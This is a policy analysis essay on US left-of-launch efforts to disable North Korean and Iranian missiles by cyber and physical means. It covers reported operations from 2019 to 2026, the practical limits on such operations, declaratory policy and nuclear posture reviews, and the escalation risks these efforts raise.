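By 2026 North Korea had the missiles that the campaign was supposed to delay. Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told senators on March 18 that North Korean ICBMs could reach the United States (Korea Daily's *North Korea ICBM can strike U.S. mainland, intelligence chief warns*, 2026). In May 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency had estimated that North Korea had fewer than ten operational ICBMs but might have 50 by 2035 (Korea Daily's *North Korea could possess 50 ICBMs by 2035, U.S. intelligence warns*).

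### Iran in 2019, 2025 and 2026

The reported case closest to the wartime use that officials had described, disabling the systems that fire missiles, is a US cyberattack on Iran. On June 20, 2019, after Iranian forces shot down a US drone, Trump backed away from a conventional strike but approved a cyberattack. Two officials told the Associated Press that it had disabled Revolutionary Guard computers that controlled rocket and missile launchers, and a third confirmed the broad outlines, all on condition of anonymity (Los Angeles Times' *U.S. struck Iranian military computers after downing of drone* (2019)). Nakashima (2019) gave a similar account in the *Washington Post*'s *With Trump's Approval, Pentagon Launched Cyber Strikes Against Iran* and said the operation had been in the works for "weeks if not months".

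Iran's telecommunications minister replied that the US had carried out "no successful attack". Experts quoted in Shephard Media's *US cyber attack on Iran shrouded in digital 'fog of war'* said outsiders couldn't verify either side's claim. The US officials had described disabled computers but no failed missile launch.

Two months later, senior officials gave the *New York Times* a different account, saying the attack had wiped out, at least temporarily, a database that the Revolutionary Guard used to plan attacks on oil tankers, and that Iran was trying to recover the data and restart some of its systems (JNS's *US cyberattack hurt Iranian capability to target oil tankers in Persian Gulf*). The operation may have hit both targets, but the second account describes an attack on a tanker database rather than on missile launchers, which makes the episode a weaker precedent for missile defense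 than the first reports suggested. *The Destabilizing Danger of Cyberattacks on Missile Systems* (Lewis and Unal, 2019) treated the Iran operation as left of launch, but called it unclear whether the earlier attacks on North Korea had worked or were "primarily a bluff".

More recent reports are better sourced, but they concern other targets. In June 2025, a cyberattack on a connected military system helped stop Iran from firing surface-to-air missiles at US bombers striking its nuclear sites, according to several unnamed officials cited in The Record's *US used cyber weapons to disrupt Iranian air defenses during 2025 strikes*. US Cyber Command said on the record that it was "proud to support" the operation but gave no details. The cyberattack did prevent launches, but it targeted air defenses at a time the US chose, whereas a defender trying to stop a ballistic missile has to act on the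 enemy's schedule. Erica Lonergan, a cyber policy researcher, told The Record that she would not generalize from the case to a conflict with China.

General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, went further in public on March 2, 2026, after the US and Israel had begun a much larger war on Iran. He said that space and cyber operations had disrupted Iranian communications and sensor networks, leaving the enemy unable "to see, coordinate or respond effectively" (Matishak, *Cyber Command disrupted Iranian comms, sensors, top general says*). Breaking Defense (2026) noted that Caine gave no details of Cyber Command's part. He also didn't claim that it had disabled ballistic missiles. Iran went on to attack Gulf states as well as US and Israeli targets, so any loss of coordination was far from complete.

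### Practical limits

The first difficulty is gaining access to North Korean systems, because the country makes little use of the internet and most of its few outside connections run through China. Schilling wrote that a missile's only link to the outside world is a wire to its launch control center, and that this link is cut once a launch begins. An attacker can look for a way in through foreign components or the systems that support the missile, but may never find one. Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon cyber official, told Sanger and Broad that "it can be hard to achieve the effects we want, when we want them".

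Mobile launchers make physical attack hard too. North Korea moves its missiles among many sites to make them hard to track. The 2026 war showed how well a dispersed force can survive even when the attacker has ample time and firepower. After five weeks of US and Israeli strikes, about half of Iran's launchers were intact, according to US intelligence assessments reported by CNN's Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues. That total may have included buried launchers that Iran couldn't reach. Israeli officials, who excluded buried systems, put the share at about 25 percent (Ynet's *Iran still has half its missile launchers despite weeks of strikes*). By early May, Iran had regained access to 30 of its 33 missile sites along the Strait of Hormuz, according to the Oman Observer's *Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026).

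*Deep in the Pentagon, a secret AI program* (Stewart, Reuters, 2018) reported that the US military was funding several classified projects that used artificial intelligence to search satellite images and other data for signs of an impending missile launch. The Trump administration wanted to more than triple one project's budget, to $83 million. The military was already testing an early prototype for tracking mobile launchers, and one source described a pilot project on North Korea. Some officials thought parts of the work could be usable in the early 2020s.

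Better detection would help a bomber crew more than a cyber unit, which would still need a way into the launcher's systems. It could also give leaders more warning, but only if the detection system was right. Experts at the RAND Corporation and elsewhere expected China and Russia to learn to trick such systems. Steven Walker, then director of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, said people still had to review their conclusions "because these systems can be fooled". Hyten, who then commanded US nuclear forces, worried that without safeguards AI could set the pace of escalation.

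Warning time is shrinking as well. Guillot told senators that North Korea's newest ICBM burns solid fuel and so can be launched with much less preparation, according to EurAsian Times' *Pentagon Raises "Red Alert" Over N.Korean Solid-Fuel Nuclear ICBMs*. An operation that depends on seeing crews fuel a missile would lose most of its time to act. War can also make access gained in peacetime less useful. Lawfare reported that, according to Israeli sources, this happened to hacked surveillance feeds in Iran once bombing began, because the people being watched changed their routines and went underground.

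Finally, the target may repair a flaw once someone has used it. Sanger and Broad wrote that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, worked for several years until the Iranians figured it out and recovered. (Lewis thought it had slowed enrichment by only a few months.) Kim reportedly ordered an investigation into US sabotage in the fall of 2016. Former officials and other sources told DefenseScoop (2025) that commanders weigh the benefit of a cyber operation against the loss of the access it uses. The US may therefore have to choose between using a flaw to sabotage tests in peacetime and saving it to stop missiles in a war.

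## When the US says it may act first, and how it views such attacks on itself

Sabotaging a missile test in peacetime requires different permission and different access from stopping a missile in wartime. In Section 1684 of the authorization act of December 2016, Congress gave the Pentagon 120 days to state an unclassified policy on when it would use left-of-launch capabilities. Defense Secretary James Mattis and General Joseph Dunford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, responded on May 10, 2017, with the *Declaratory Policy, Concept of Operations, and Employment Guidelines for Left-of-Launch Capability*. The public part is about three pages long. Censors blacked out nearly all of the classified annex but left its list of acronyms, which includes a "Special Program for Missile Defeat".

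### Before a war and during one

Mattis and Dunford drew their main line at the start of a war. Before that point, a left-of-launch action that amounts to a use of force would probably need the President's approval, as an act of national or collective self-defense. They claimed a right to use force against an imminent attack as well as one that had already happened, and listed what to weigh in deciding whether an attack is imminent:

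- how much time remains to counter the threat, and whether waiting could mean missing a limited chance to prevent widespread harm
- the nature and immediacy of the threat
- the probability of an attack
- whether the attack would continue a pattern of armed activity
- how large the attack would probably be, and how much damage it would do if nobody acted
- whether later chances to act effectively would cause less collateral harm

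This is broader than the everyday meaning of "imminent". An attack could be weeks away and still qualify if today is the last good chance to stop it. A bomber crew's last chance depends mainly on what the enemy does with its launchers, but a cyber unit may lose its chance because of a software update. If North Korea is about to replace computers that the US has broken into, the US is running out of time to stop a missile even though the attack is no closer. Mattis and Dunford did not address that case. The final factor might even favor acting at once, since the later alternative could be bombing, which would probably hurt more people.

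They also wrote that some actions need not count as force, such as gathering intelligence or developing capabilities for use against an imminent attack. They added that self-defense "requires preparation well before that threat materializes". In a cyber operation, preparation usually means breaking into a foreign military's systems in peacetime. The imminence test may therefore never apply to the break-in, which is the step the target is most likely to discover before a war.

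Once a war has begun, left-of-launch actions become part of the fighting and may fall under a regional commander's authority, subject to orders from the President or the defense secretary. Mattis and Dunford listed missile factories, depots, launchers, and command and control equipment as generally lawful targets, without distinguishing nuclear command from any other kind. Their concept of operations reads mostly like a plan for an air campaign, and the unclassified text does not contain the word "cyber". The concept combines kinetic or non-kinetic attacks on missiles with suppression of air defenses, fighter escorts and fighter sweeps.

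In written questions after a House hearing in April 2016, Rogers asked what intelligence a President would need before ordering a preemptive attack on a nuclear-armed state. Gortney replied that the President would probably need timely, reliable intelligence on the adversary's intentions, and persistent tracking of its strategic weapons so that the attack would succeed with less risk of retaliation. Syring referred the question to Strategic Command. McKeon, answering a related question, said the Pentagon already had enough policy guidance to act before launch. He mentioned a recent war game, Nimble Titan 16, that had examined when allies would support such action.

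Gortney's standard is stricter than the one Mattis and Dunford later gave Congress because it also covers whether acting would work. Their factors only help decide whether the US may act. A lawful attack that missed a quarter of North Korea's missiles could provoke the retaliation it was supposed to prevent. Commanders might not need to know where every launcher is to use a cyber operation, but they would need similar confidence that it would disable every missile that mattered.

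### The legal basis for disrupting North Korean tests

A missile test is not an imminent attack. A test flight into the sea scores low on immediacy, probability and expected damage, and the US would normally have later chances to act. It is therefore unclear what legal basis there could have been for the sabotage that the *New York Times* reported. Waxman (2017), in *Cyber-Ops and North Korean Missile Systems*, raised the main questions about this two months before the Pentagon sent its policy to Congress.

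Waxman, a law professor at Columbia University, first asked whether the government regarded the sabotage as force. According to the Pentagon's law of war manual, a cyber operation is likely to count as force if causing the same effects by physical means would. Bombing a missile on its pad would be force, so blowing it up with code probably would be too. Code that corrupted test data or slowed a factory might not be. The government's approach weighs context, target, location and intent. Waxman thought this left "a lot of room to argue this either way", and he assumed that officials wanted to keep that flexibility.

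If the sabotage did not amount to a use of force, the imminence test did not apply. That is the easiest legal basis to defend, but it fits modest interference better than destroying missiles in the first seconds of launch, which was the reported aim.

The alternative is self-defense, which would require a very broad doctrine of preemption. Waxman noted reports that Obama had said he would have targeted North Korea's leaders and weapons sites if he thought it would work. Ash Carter, Obama's last defense secretary, had favored preemptive strikes on North Korean missiles since the Clinton administration. Neither fact shows what government lawyers concluded. North Korea's missile program also violated UN Security Council resolutions, but that alone does not entitle another country to use force.

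Waxman expected legal answers to develop slowly because neither government was likely to discuss the operations. He was more confident about how the US would view such an attack on itself. He suspected that the US would think it quite reasonable to treat a disabling cyberattack on its missile systems as an armed attack, which would justify force in self-defense.

### The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review

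Eleven months later the Pentagon went further. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Nuclear Posture Review* (2018), a statement of US nuclear policy, said the country would consider using nuclear weapons only in "extreme circumstances", which "could include significant non-nuclear strategic attacks". Its examples were attacks on civilians or infrastructure in the US or allied and partner countries, and attacks on US or allied nuclear forces, their command and control, or the systems that detect and assess an attack.

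The declaratory passage does not specify the means of attack, but elsewhere the Pentagon counted cyber among non-nuclear strategic threats. A cyberattack that blinded US warning satellites, or cut the President off from missile crews, could therefore qualify. The words "could" and "significant" do not commit the US to a nuclear reply, and the Pentagon said it was deliberately keeping some ambiguity.

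This was a warning to other countries, not an endorsement of US left-of-launch operations. *US May Consider Nuclear Response to 'Extreme' Non-Nuclear Attack* (2018) reports that Patrick Shanahan, then deputy defense secretary, called it a "stabilizing" clarification of long-standing policy. The article also said the review appeared to widen the circumstances in which the US might use nuclear weapons first. Both descriptions are fair, because the US had never ruled out first use but had now told potential attackers which targets, if attacked, could lead to it.

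The Pentagon discussed left-of-launch action 12 pages later, writing that the US had the warning systems and "strike capabilities" to degrade North Korean missiles before launch. The passage does not mention cyber operations, and "strike" suggests bombs more than code. Still, a North Korean officer could read in the same document that the US might retaliate with nuclear weapons if its nuclear forces were attacked, and that it was prepared to attack North Korea's nuclear forces.

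### Later reviews

| Document | Action before launch | Non-nuclear attacks on the US |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 report to Congress | Allowed before a war if an attack is imminent; in war, commanders may have authority | Outside its subject |
| 2018 Nuclear Posture Review | US can degrade North Korean missiles | Could justify nuclear use; nuclear command among the listed targets |
| 2019 Missile Defense Review | Described as part of a conflict already under way | Refers to the 2018 nuclear policy |
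| 2022 reviews | Included in "missile defeat" | Nuclear weapons deter a "narrow range" of such attacks |
| 2026 nuclear strategy review | No public policy in officials' August preview | Officials say declaratory policy will not change |

The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *2019 Missile Defense Review* (2019) was more cautious about timing than the 2017 report. The Pentagon wrote that US forces would attack missiles before launch "if deterrence and diplomacy fail" and a conflict with a rogue state or a regional conflict follows. It neither repeated nor renounced its earlier claim to a right to act before a war.

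The funding appeared to favor physical strikes. Congress had provided more than $700 million over two years for finding, targeting and destroying North Korea's mobile missiles and for other regional operations. The Pentagon planned further spending on surveillance, warning intelligence and fast long-range weapons. It also gave officials six months to recommend an organization to lead the work. Congress had told the Pentagon two years earlier to put someone in charge of acquisition.

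The Biden administration's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* set a "very high bar" for nuclear use. It kept nuclear weapons as a deterrent to a few kinds of non-nuclear attack with strategic effect, but its declaratory policy did not list the targets of such attacks. The administration considered promising never to use nuclear weapons first, and declaring that their sole purpose was to deter or respond to nuclear attacks. It rejected both policies because rivals were developing non-nuclear weapons that could do strategic damage.

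The missile defense review published with it defined missile defeat to include countering the "development" and "acquisition" of missiles as well as their use. That definition is broad enough to cover sabotaged tests, sanctions and export controls, and it does not require an imminent attack. In remarks published as CSIS's *The 2022 Missile Defense Review*, a speaker presenting the review said it covered "any and all left of launch and any and all right of launch capabilities". CSIS analysis suggested that left-of-launch measures would help determine how much active defense the US needed against North Korea. Planners can size defenses this way only if they can rely on those measures.

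Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators in March 2026 that the second Trump administration would not conduct a formal nuclear posture review, and called the declaratory policy of Trump's first term "very good" (Arms Control Today, *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers*). The Pentagon began a less formal "nuclear strategy review" instead (Arms Control Association, *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, 2026). In August, Colby and Admiral Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command, confirmed that declaratory policy would stay the same (Liang, *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push*, 2026). A severe non-nuclear attack on American nuclear command could therefore still lead a President to consider a nuclear response.

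Liang also relayed an NBC News report that the new review would put less emphasis on "damage limitation", the long-standing requirement to be able to keep an enemy's nuclear forces from retaliating after a US first strike. Colby said of the US and China that "nobody's going to be in a position where they can absolutely dominate". That is hard to reconcile with Guetlein's suggestion in April that left of launch would be part of the defense against Chinese missiles, because disabling much of China's nuclear force before it could fire would also be damage limitation.

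### Would other countries see it the same way?

The main objection to these operations is that they invite others to do the same, and could push a frightened government into firing. In a passage that Waxman quotes, Sanger and Broad warned that if the US hacks the systems that launch North Korea's nuclear missiles, Russia and China could take that as permission to hack American ones. A government that thought it could secretly disable its rival's nuclear controls might also be more tempted to strike first.

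The US position is that an attack on its nuclear command could justify a nuclear reply, and another nuclear state could reach the same conclusion about an American attack on its own command. US officials might answer that North Korea's weapons are illegal and America's are not, but Kim's reaction would depend on what he thought he was about to lose. He also has more to fear from a given attack, because North Korea has far fewer missiles and a given flaw could threaten a much larger share of them than of America's. In 2022 the Pentagon said it had designed US nuclear forces to withstand an initial attack and did not rely on launching while under attack.

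The comparison is weaker for sabotaged tests. A missile in development is not yet part of a working nuclear force, and its failure does not cut a leader off from the weapons he already has. The objection applies most strongly to attacks on nuclear command and on missiles ready to fire.

Lewis and Unal argue that a state in a conflict may have to use its missiles or lose them. They think it hardly matters whether the US capability is real, because belief in it is enough to undermine a government's confidence in its own weapons. Whether that makes the government more likely to fire depends on how likely it already thinks war is.

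Suppose that firing first makes war certain and does a leader 100 units of harm. If he waits, he may avoid war, but a war that comes after he has lost missiles to sabotage does him 125 units of harm. He should wait unless he thinks war is more than 80 percent likely. If losing the missiles would raise the harm to 200 units, the threshold falls to 50 percent. Fear of sabotage is therefore unlikely to start a war in quiet times but could matter a great deal in a crisis, especially if the leader also takes the sabotage as a sign that an attack is coming.

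Firing early may not help Kim if the sabotage is already inside the missiles. He might also gain almost nothing by going first, because the US has said that his regime would not survive any nuclear use. He is more likely to respond by letting field commanders launch without orders from the capital, or by keeping missiles ready to fire at all times. Either would make his force harder to disable but would increase the risk of a mistaken or unauthorized launch.

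The last part of the argument is that the target cannot easily tell spying from preparation for an attack. Lewis and Unal point out that malicious code could sit in a missile command system for months or years until a trigger activates it. An engineer who finds the code may be able to work out what it does now, but not what its owner could add later. The Pentagon's distinction between gathering intelligence and using force depends partly on its own officials' intent, which the engineer cannot see. The danger is plausible, but neither Waxman nor Lewis and Unal cite a case in which a government moved toward firing because it found an intrusion.

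The US *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* warned against unknowingly crossing an adversary's "misunderstood or ambiguous threshold" for nuclear use, and proposed to reduce the risk through intelligence analysis, war games and other exercises. That passage did not apply the warning to left-of-launch operations.

### What officials can answer

US officials have only partly said that the US would limit these operations to smaller states. In 2016 McKeon told the House subcommittee that long-standing US policy was not to build missile defenses that could threaten Russia's or China's nuclear deterrent. The 2019 and 2022 missile reviews relied on nuclear deterrence against those countries' long-range missiles. But these statements concerned defense of US territory, mostly with interceptors. The 2019 plan for attacks "within a region" could include Chinese or Russian shorter-range missiles, and Trump's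 2025 order and Guetlein's testimony have since made the limit even less clear. Limiting the operations to smaller states also doesn't reassure North Korea, whose small force gives it the most reason to fear losing its missiles.

Officials have also said that the US would use force before a war only against an imminent attack. This is the central restraint in the 2017 policy, and it rules out disabling a rival's missiles merely because they might be useful someday. But it does not cover peacetime intrusions that fall short of force, and the target cannot verify that the US will wait. The reported campaign against North Korean tests makes the promise less convincing.

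A third answer is that the alternatives may be worse. Relying only on interceptors leaves the US exposed to a large attack, and bombing launchers kills people and is impossible to hide. The best example of cyber as the milder choice is the 2019 operation against Iran, which Trump approved after backing away from a conventional strike, although Iran had no nuclear weapons. When Gortney, McKeon and Hyten made the public case, they cited cost, numbers and additional options rather than this argument. The Pentagon instead stressed that interceptors could be the milder choice. Its 2019 review called missile defenses stabilizing because they offer an alternative to offensive strikes, and its 2022 review said they "may be less escalatory than employing offensive systems". By that reasoning, cyber operations look restrained compared with bombing but not compared with interceptors.

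Some strategists would go further and put all nuclear systems off limits to cyberattack. Waxman asked how the reported operations fit with any talks the US was holding with China or others on such limits. Mattis and Dunford made no exception for nuclear systems when they listed command and control among lawful wartime targets. A ban covering only nuclear command would still let the US sabotage missile parts and tests. It would mostly constrain operations against Russia and China, whose shared command systems are the most efficient targets and the most dangerous to attack.
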